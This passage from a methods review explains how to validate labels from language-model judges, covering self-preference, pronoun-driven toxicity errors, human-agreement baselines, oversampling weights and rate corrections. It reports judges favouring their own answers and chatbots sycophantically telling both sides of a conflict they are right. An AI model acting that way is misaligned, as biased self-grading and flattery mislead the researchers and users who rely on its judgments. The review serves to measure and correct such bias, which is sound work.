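If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, D is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't get a high D just for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its D, which measures favouritism, was only +0.97 because the other judges also tended to rank that answer near the top.

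D was positive for all eight models. It averaged +1.22 places out of a possible seven, and ranged from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model had written each answer lowered the average by only 0.09, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

These figures don't show that the models recognise their own writing, because a model that treats a certain dose as safe will recommend it and then approve the recommendation when it acts as judge. The figures also don't show which judge was right, because the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete. A model that disagrees with the panel about its own answer could occasionally be correct.

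Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the apparent self-preference in earlier studies was uncertainty. They took cases in which a judge compared its own answer with a better one from another model, replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model, and asked the judge again. If the judge is only guessing on questions it can't answer, it should choose the third model's bad answer about as often as its own.

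The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured across four earlier experiments. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B gave its own inferior answers a 42.7% chance of being better, only 1.4 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Some larger models kept a clear bias after the control was applied. Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the judges in this study are much older than those tested by Ansari and colleagues, whose study had no such control.

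This helps little when the labels need to be correct. A judge that guesses on questions it can't answer will still approve many wrong answers, and these will tend to be on questions that the judge's own model gets wrong. When that model is the one being evaluated, the labels are least reliable on the errors that matter most.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having judges score selections on a task with no correct answer. In blind scoring, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. But judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. Removing authorship cues is therefore still sensible, even if it does little about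 preferences that come from the text itself.

The bias can be large enough to change a ranking. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 overrated its own responses by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench, a test in which judges score medical conversations against a list of criteria. Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for other Llama models. The bias was fairly low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

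Using a different model as the judge may not prevent bias, because related models can share a preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore studies family-level bias in panels whose members never score their own outputs. It also cites a 2025 finding that judges favour models that behave like them.

### A judge's bias on human-written text

Judges can also make systematic errors on human-written text. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models relabel 1.25 million comments from news sites that crowd workers had already labelled as toxic or not. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labelled it non-toxic when "they" replaced "you".

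Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" or similar word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the bias created a false trend. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 according to the crowd's. On a sample of the comments, rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise, which is good evidence that the word itself caused much of it.

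Haiku also flagged comments containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word didn't raise its false-positive rate, though turns with three or more were flagged more often than turns with none. An evaluator who had tested Haiku only on chatbot conversations would therefore have missed the problem on forums, and testing only on forum comments would have suggested a serious problem with chatbot responses, because they address the user so often.

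Overall agreement is a poor guide to this kind of bias. Yue and Vance compared seven sets of model labels, adjusted so that each set flagged about as many comments as the crowd did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed best with the crowd, with a kappa of 0.33, but had the largest error in the trend. Gemma 3 27B had a kappa of 0.26 and no clear error in the trend. They also proved that labels from a judge with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments the judge mislabeled.

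Explaining in the judge's prompt that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased the error in Haiku's trend by 0.26 points.

### Agreement between people as a standard

Language-model judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is a common defense of using them. In the audit of 1,050 responses from seven models, the judge's kappa with each person was at least as high as the kappa between the two people. Valjakka and colleagues' best judges came close, with kappas of up to 0.78 on one model's answers, compared with 0.81 between the annotators.

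Such a result shows that, on that body of text, the judge could replace one of the readers without much loss of agreement, which is useful if the alternative is a single reader. But it doesn't show that the judge makes the same mistakes as people, or that its mistakes are spread as evenly as theirs. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that judges differ in what they reward, including whether they favour long responses, and warns that a single figure for agreement with people can hide these differences.

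People's mistakes are also easier to reduce by asking someone else. The annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually, but 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Asking the same judge again adds much less. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku a second time on a sample of the comments, only 2.4% of its labels changed, so it repeated nearly all of its errors. Repetition can still help to find difficult items, though it can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time. In Pangakis and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was 19 points more accurate on texts that it labelled the same way every time than on the rest.

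Disagreement between people also limits what a comparison with their labels can show. If two people give different yes-or-no labels to an item, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, or 9.7%, so their average error rate was at least 4.8%. With the factual prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 made 112 errors on the 900 answers, GPT-5.4 made 123 and GPT-5-mini made 124. These differences are too small to rank the three judges when dozens of the human labels may be wrong.

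The problem was greater on TRIVIA+, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.46. Many of its answers came with long sources, and annotators could easily miss a detail.

People can understand a comment and still disagree about whether it is toxic, so the number of people asked can change the result. Yue and Vance measured how much more often a reply is toxic when the comment above it is toxic. The ratio was 2.39 when they used the majority vote of all the crowd workers who had rated each comment, and 1.63 when they used one worker's label for each comment. Even a judge that reproduced human labels perfectly would give a different ratio depending on which set it matched.

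## How to validate labels on generated responses

To validate response labels, a researcher has careful readers label a sample of the responses independently, then compares their labels with the main ones. Two people who each read 300 responses at three minutes apiece need 30 hours in total, so it helps to know when validation is necessary.

### When response labels need separate validation

The need for validation is clearest when a claim about responses rests on labels for something else. In the seven-model corpus, only about 7% of the responses to malicious prompts were harmful, so prompt labels can't support a claim about harmful responses. Labels on human-written text can't either, because they describe what a person wrote, and labels inherited from an instruction only describe what the model was supposed to write.

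Labels also need new checks when the model or its settings change. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent the same accounts of personal conflicts to four chatbots through their programming interfaces and their consumer websites. In one test, they presented each conflict twice, once from each side. DeepSeek told both sides they were in the right in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface, but in 43% on the website. On most other measures, the websites gave more sycophantic answers. A website may add its own instructions to the prompt, so responses under the same model name can differ considerably. When the mix of responses changes this much, the precision measured for a judge on the earlier responses no longer applies, and its other error rates may have changed too.

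A judge may also have been validated on different text from the text it labels. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) checks its automatic labels against a human reader's on responses from three frontier models. The study also labels responses from ten open-weight models, and the accuracy of those labels is unknown.

Rare behaviour needs validation even if the judge is good, because a low false-alarm rate can still make most of its flags wrong.

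Labels such as "lie" depend on the model's beliefs, so readers need both the response and a record of what the model answers under neutral prompts.

### When existing labels are enough

A human reader adds little when a program can compare a response with a known answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Klem and Peters' test with two-sided conflicts worked this way. The chatbot had to reply with one of two fixed verdicts, and a program checked whether it had cleared both sides. Only 16 of 19,000 pairs lacked a usable verdict. Looking through a few dozen outputs is still sensible, in case the program misreads an unusual format.

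Searching for refusal phrases can mislabel responses, because a response can refuse in other words, or start with an apology and then comply. An exact match is sufficient only when the matched text is what the researcher wants to measure.

Claims about prompts don't need labels on responses, though the prompt labels may need checking. Among the prompts labeled safe in the dataset, annotators for *Paved with True Intents* judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones to be harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. The "safe" labels were therefore less reliable on adversarial prompts, which are designed to disguise harmful intent.

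The amount of validation should also depend on the claim. Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that a model used to sort text needs to agree with human coders, while a claim that a model has some psychological property needs much more evidence. A researcher who wants to call a model dishonest therefore needs more evidence than a judge that reliably finds false statements.

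### Sampling and reading the responses

The researcher first settles the label's definition, including the threshold and how to treat borderline cases. These choices can change a result more than the judge's mistakes do. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a judge scored responses for harm from 1 to 5. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowered the headline figure, an average over seven models, from 74.5% to 59.5%. Most of the drop came from two small Llama models that often wrote borderline responses.

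The next step is to draw the sample from every model and condition, and from each of the judge's labels. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) sampled 185 of 6,830 responses to harmful requests, with five or six from each of 36 combinations of model and test configuration. This covers every combination, but five or six responses are too few to show how accurate the judge is on any one of them. Even if the judge labels all six correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 39%.

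Sampling by judge label matters because a random sample contains mostly easy cases. For *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a person labelled 100 randomly chosen responses and agreed with the judge on 93. The same person read 25 responses from a difficult group, which the judge had labelled either as safe or as failures to understand the prompt, and agreed on only 15.

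Readers should see the prompt, the response, the label's definition and any source they need, but not the model's name, the experimental condition or the judge's verdict. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) instead showed readers a judge's label and asked whether it was correct. Readers may accept a plausible label without thinking of another, so the measured accuracies are probably too high. Even so, the two readers accepted only 51% and 73% of the labels for whether a response stayed on topic.

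Two people should label each response independently, and the researcher should keep their original labels after settling disagreements. With only one reader, the researcher can't tell the judge's mistakes from the reader's. In 183 of 185 cases, the two readers for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* agreed on whether the model had refused, so their labels are a firm standard for checking the judge. The two readers who audited the seven-model corpus had different thresholds for harm, so the judge's measured accuracy there depends on which reader's labels are treated as correct.

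Researchers should set aside part of the sample until the judge's prompt is final. Lin recommends refining the prompt on one set of coded texts and then testing it on another. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wordings on the same 200 responses, and each wording has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck. Different wordings usually share many errors, which makes the inflation smaller. Testing the final prompt on the responses that were set aside avoids it.

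The researcher then reports errors separately for each label and each model. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, the automatic labels matched the human reader's on 72 of 105 responses, or 69%. They matched on 35 of the 38 responses the reader called compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 the reader called safe help. The automatic labels may be good enough for finding compliance, but not for measuring how often a model gives safe help.

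The last step is to retest the probe or evaluation on the readers' labels. The probe keeps its weights and threshold, and the test should include no prompts from its training data. A lower score suggests that the old labels had inflated its performance, though wrong labels can also make a probe look worse than it is. The audit in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* covered responses where a model's refusal label differed from most other models' labels. Most of these labels were wrong for one small model, OLMoE-1B-7B. That model also had the lowest detector scores just before the response, so its low scores are weak evidence about the detector.

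### Two validation designs

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. The models gave 35,055 responses. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every treatment or resource in each response and recorded whether the response recommended it, advised against it, did both or only mentioned it.

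The team validated the judge on 300 responses, each read by two of eight coders. The coders saw the treatments highlighted in the text but not the judge's labels for them. Because most mentions were recommendations, the team oversampled responses in which the judge had found mixed advice or advice against a treatment, and limited how many could come from one model or condition.

Before the main coding, the coders practised on two sets of ten difficult responses. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and had set the thresholds in advance. They could go ahead if alpha for "advised against" was at least 0.80, but had to revise the instructions first if it was between 0.67 and 0.80. They then used 100 responses to study errors and improve the coding guide, and kept the other 200 for a single comparison with the judge.

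On those 200 responses, alpha for "advised against" was 0.84 between the coders and 0.83 between the judge and the coders, which strongly supports using the judge for this label. The coders agreed much less on whether a response told the user to consult a professional, with an alpha of only 0.39. They found this advice in 74% of responses, while the judge found it in 85%. The judge also found it in 85% of the whole corpus. That figure is therefore probably too high, but the sample doesn't directly show by how much, because it over-represents some kinds of response.

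Flathers and colleagues also report that the judge found 98% of the treatments. They warn that this is probably an overestimate, because the coders could confirm a highlighted treatment with two clicks but had to search for a missed one and copy it out.

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) studied a chatbot that helped young adults reflect on their careers. They wanted to label 17,930 messages from a randomised trial in which other participants answered similar questions in a written journal. The twelve kinds of label included whether the chatbot gave advice and whether it challenged a participant's plan.

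Two coders practised on 40 messages, revised their instructions and then separately labelled 200 more, half from the chatbot and half from participants. The messages they agreed on became the answer key. Four models then labelled the messages that the researchers hadn't used as examples in the prompt. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a model for a label if its agreement with the key was no more than 0.05 below the agreement between the coders. The table gives kappas for four of the labels.

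| Label | Two coders | GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Advice | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Insight | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

GPT-5.6 Luna Pro passed validation on ten of the twelve labels, and the team used Claude Sonnet 5 for the other two, insight and challenge. An average over all twelve labels would not have shown that a second model was needed.

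The rule is more lenient than it looks, because the answer key leaves out the messages on which the coders disagreed, so the models had an easier test than the coders did. The rule's margin of 0.05 is also small compared with the sampling error. For closed questions, the coders' kappa of 0.82 on 100 messages has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so a model could pass or fail by chance. The team also used the same messages to choose between the models and to report their accuracy. A frozen test set like that of Flathers and colleagues would have avoided this.

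The challenge label is the least certain. In the final labels, only 1.2% of the chatbot's messages in the larger of the trial's two studies contain a challenge, so 100 messages would include about one. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on challenges depend heavily on one model's labels. They validated the labels only on the larger study's messages. The other study used a different system prompt, and they treat its results as descriptive.

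### Correcting a measured rate

Once the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the share of responses that it flags. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the judge flags a share

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful responses that it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

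θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 responses. The researcher has the judge's error rates on human-written text, and later measures its error rates on the generated responses.

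| Error rates measured on | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.89 = 12.4% |
| The generated responses | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3% |

The error rates from human-written text suggest that the judge misses slightly more responses than it wrongly flags. On the generated responses, it catches about 747 of the 933 harmful ones, missing about 186, and wrongly flags about 453 harmless ones. The raw figure of 12% is therefore more than a quarter too high, and correcting it with the error rates from human-written text makes it less accurate.

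If the judge had flagged only 4% of the responses, the second set of error rates would give an estimated rate of −1.3%. A negative estimate means false alarms alone could explain all the flags. Researchers usually report it as zero, but they can't tell from the data whether the true rate is zero or just low.

The corrected rate also has a margin of error, which depends on both samples. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

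[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of responses the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the validation sample. With n = 10,000 and a random validation sample of 272 harmless and 28 harmful responses, the corrected rate is 9.3% plus or minus 3.7 points. About 70% of the variance comes from the specificity term, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to more than nine-tenths of the responses. Reading more harmless responses is therefore important when the aim is to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour.

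### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts with the judge's average and subtracts the judge's average error on the validation sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of a mean as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

Here f is the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and Y is the human label. The first sum is over the N responses that only the judge has labelled. The second is over the n responses that people have also labelled. The second term is called the rectifier.

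In the example above, suppose people read 300 randomly chosen responses and find 28 harmful ones. The judge flags 22 of these and 14 harmless ones, 36 in total. Its average error is (36 − 28)/300, or 2.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 2.7% = 9.3%.

The 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

which gives a margin of about 3.0 points. The readers' labels alone also give a rate of 9.3% (28 out of 300), with a margin of 3.3 points. In this case, 10,000 judge labels improve the estimate about as much as reading another 67 responses would. A better judge would help much more. With only three errors in 300, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

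Prediction-powered inference in this basic form requires the validation sample and the remaining responses to come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful responses changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the true rate in the example falls to 2% the next month, the judge will flag 6.5% of responses. Subtracting the old average error gives 3.8%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 2%.

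### Comparing two models

The condition that a judge's error rates stay the same often fails when the model being judged changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this by having two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

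Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows what different methods would have reported with this judge. PPI++ is a refined version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to a poor judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
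| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate validation samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the raw result worse and would have led an evaluator to choose the less accurate model with great confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the difference between them, and its interval excludes the true difference. When J is this low, it is better to use another judge or collect more human labels.

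The size of the problem depends on the subject. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma still scored 4.6 points lower on the raw labels, although the two models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, whenever a judge compares models.

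### Rare behaviours and sample size

Random samples contain few examples of rare behaviour. At the 3.66% rate the judge found in the seven-model corpus, 300 random responses would include about 11 harmful ones. If a judge catches 9 of the 11, its measured sensitivity is 0.82, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.95, so the judge could be missing anywhere from about 5% to 48% of harmful responses.

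To get a margin of error of about 8 points, the researcher would need around 100 harmful responses. If 3.66% of responses are harmful, finding that many would mean reading about 2,730 random responses. Two readers, each spending three minutes per response, would need about 270 hours in total.

Oversampling reduces the work by taking a larger share of the responses likely to be harmful, such as those the judge flagged. The researcher then has to weight each sampled response by the number of responses it represents. If a sample includes 100 of 1,000 flagged responses and 100 of 20,000 unflagged ones, each flagged response has a weight of 10 and each unflagged response a weight of 200.

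The audit by Mishra and colleagues shows how much these weights can matter, because it over-represents flagged responses. The published agreement figures imply that the first reader called 138 of the judge's 163 flagged responses harmful, along with 23 of the 887 that the judge had passed. The calculation below assumes that the flagged and passed responses in the audit are each typical of their group in the corpus.

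| Judge's label | Audited | Harmful, first reader | In the corpus | Estimated harmful in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 163 | 138 | 1,535 | 1,300 |
| Harmless | 887 | 23 | 40,409 | 1,048 |
| Total | 1,050 | 161 | 41,944 | 2,348 |

In the audit, the judge caught 138 of 161 harmful responses, or 86%. With the weights, it caught only about 1,300 of 2,348, or 55%, because each miss in the audit represents about 46 responses in the corpus. By the first reader's standard, about 5.6% of the corpus would be harmful instead of 3.66%.

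Specificity must also be calculated with the weights. Putting the unweighted error rates from this audit into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harmful rate of 1.0%, less than a fifth of the weighted estimate. If an audit oversamples by judge label, its report should give the number of responses in each group so that others can calculate the weights.

The second reader called fewer responses harmful, and those labels give a rate of 3.1% and a sensitivity of 68%. The two readers' estimates differ by more than the sampling error on either one, so agreeing on a definition would help more here than reading another few hundred responses.

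Oversampling flagged responses gives a good estimate of precision, but sensitivity also depends on how many harmful responses the judge passed. Suppose people read 150 of the 40,409 passed responses and find nothing harmful. The true share could still be 2%, which would mean about 800 missed responses. It is usually better to split the passed responses further, using a second judge or a lower threshold, and read more from the suspicious group. Prompt labels can also guide the sampling. Nearly all the responses that the judge flagged in this corpus followed malicious prompts, so misses are probably more common there. The sample should still include some responses to benign prompts, because it would otherwise miss any harm there.

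### Whether the judge is worth using

A researcher who has paid people to read a random sample could report the share of responses they found harmful, without using a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when adding a judge improves that estimate. They assume that the judge labels an unlimited number of responses, that its sensitivity and specificity are equal, and that the researcher uses the Rogan–Gladen correction. Sensitivity and specificity must then be at least 0.85 if half the responses are harmful. The same formula gives a minimum of about 0.93 if 9% are harmful and about 0.97 if 3.66% are.

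Many judges don't reach this standard. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and using the readers' labels alone gave a more precise result than using any of the judges. GPT-4.1 mini met the standard on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. PPI++ is less demanding because its estimate moves towards the readers' average as the judge gets worse.

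A random sample with human labels may be enough to estimate a single overall rate. A judge is more useful when the researcher wants a label on every response, for example to train a probe or to find the worst cases. But each model being evaluated needs its own validation sample, so the human work grows with the number of models. Reading 300 responses from each of seven models would take two people 210 hours. Fiedler suggests first checking whether the judge's error rates are stable across the models, and sharing a validation sample in later evaluations only if they are.

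### Problems that validation can't repair

Correct labels on responses don't make the prompts representative. If a benchmark consists of attempts to trick a model, even perfect labels can't show how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. Likewise, a set of deliberately elicited errors can't show how often the model makes those errors in ordinary use.

Validation also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, such as a false answer and an instruction to lie. To separate them, the researcher has to collect responses in which one occurs without the other.

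Readers also miss things, and when two of them make the same mistake, comparing their labels won't reveal it. For questions of fact, checking a reference is a better way to catch such mistakes than adding a third reader with the same training.

Validation results also go out of date. Flathers and colleagues could specify a dated version for only five of their 41 models. The developers of some of the others can update them without notice, so a judge's error rates on this year's responses may not apply to responses from a model with the same name next year. If researchers save the responses and their labels, they can at least run a new judge on the old sample and check whether new responses still resemble it.
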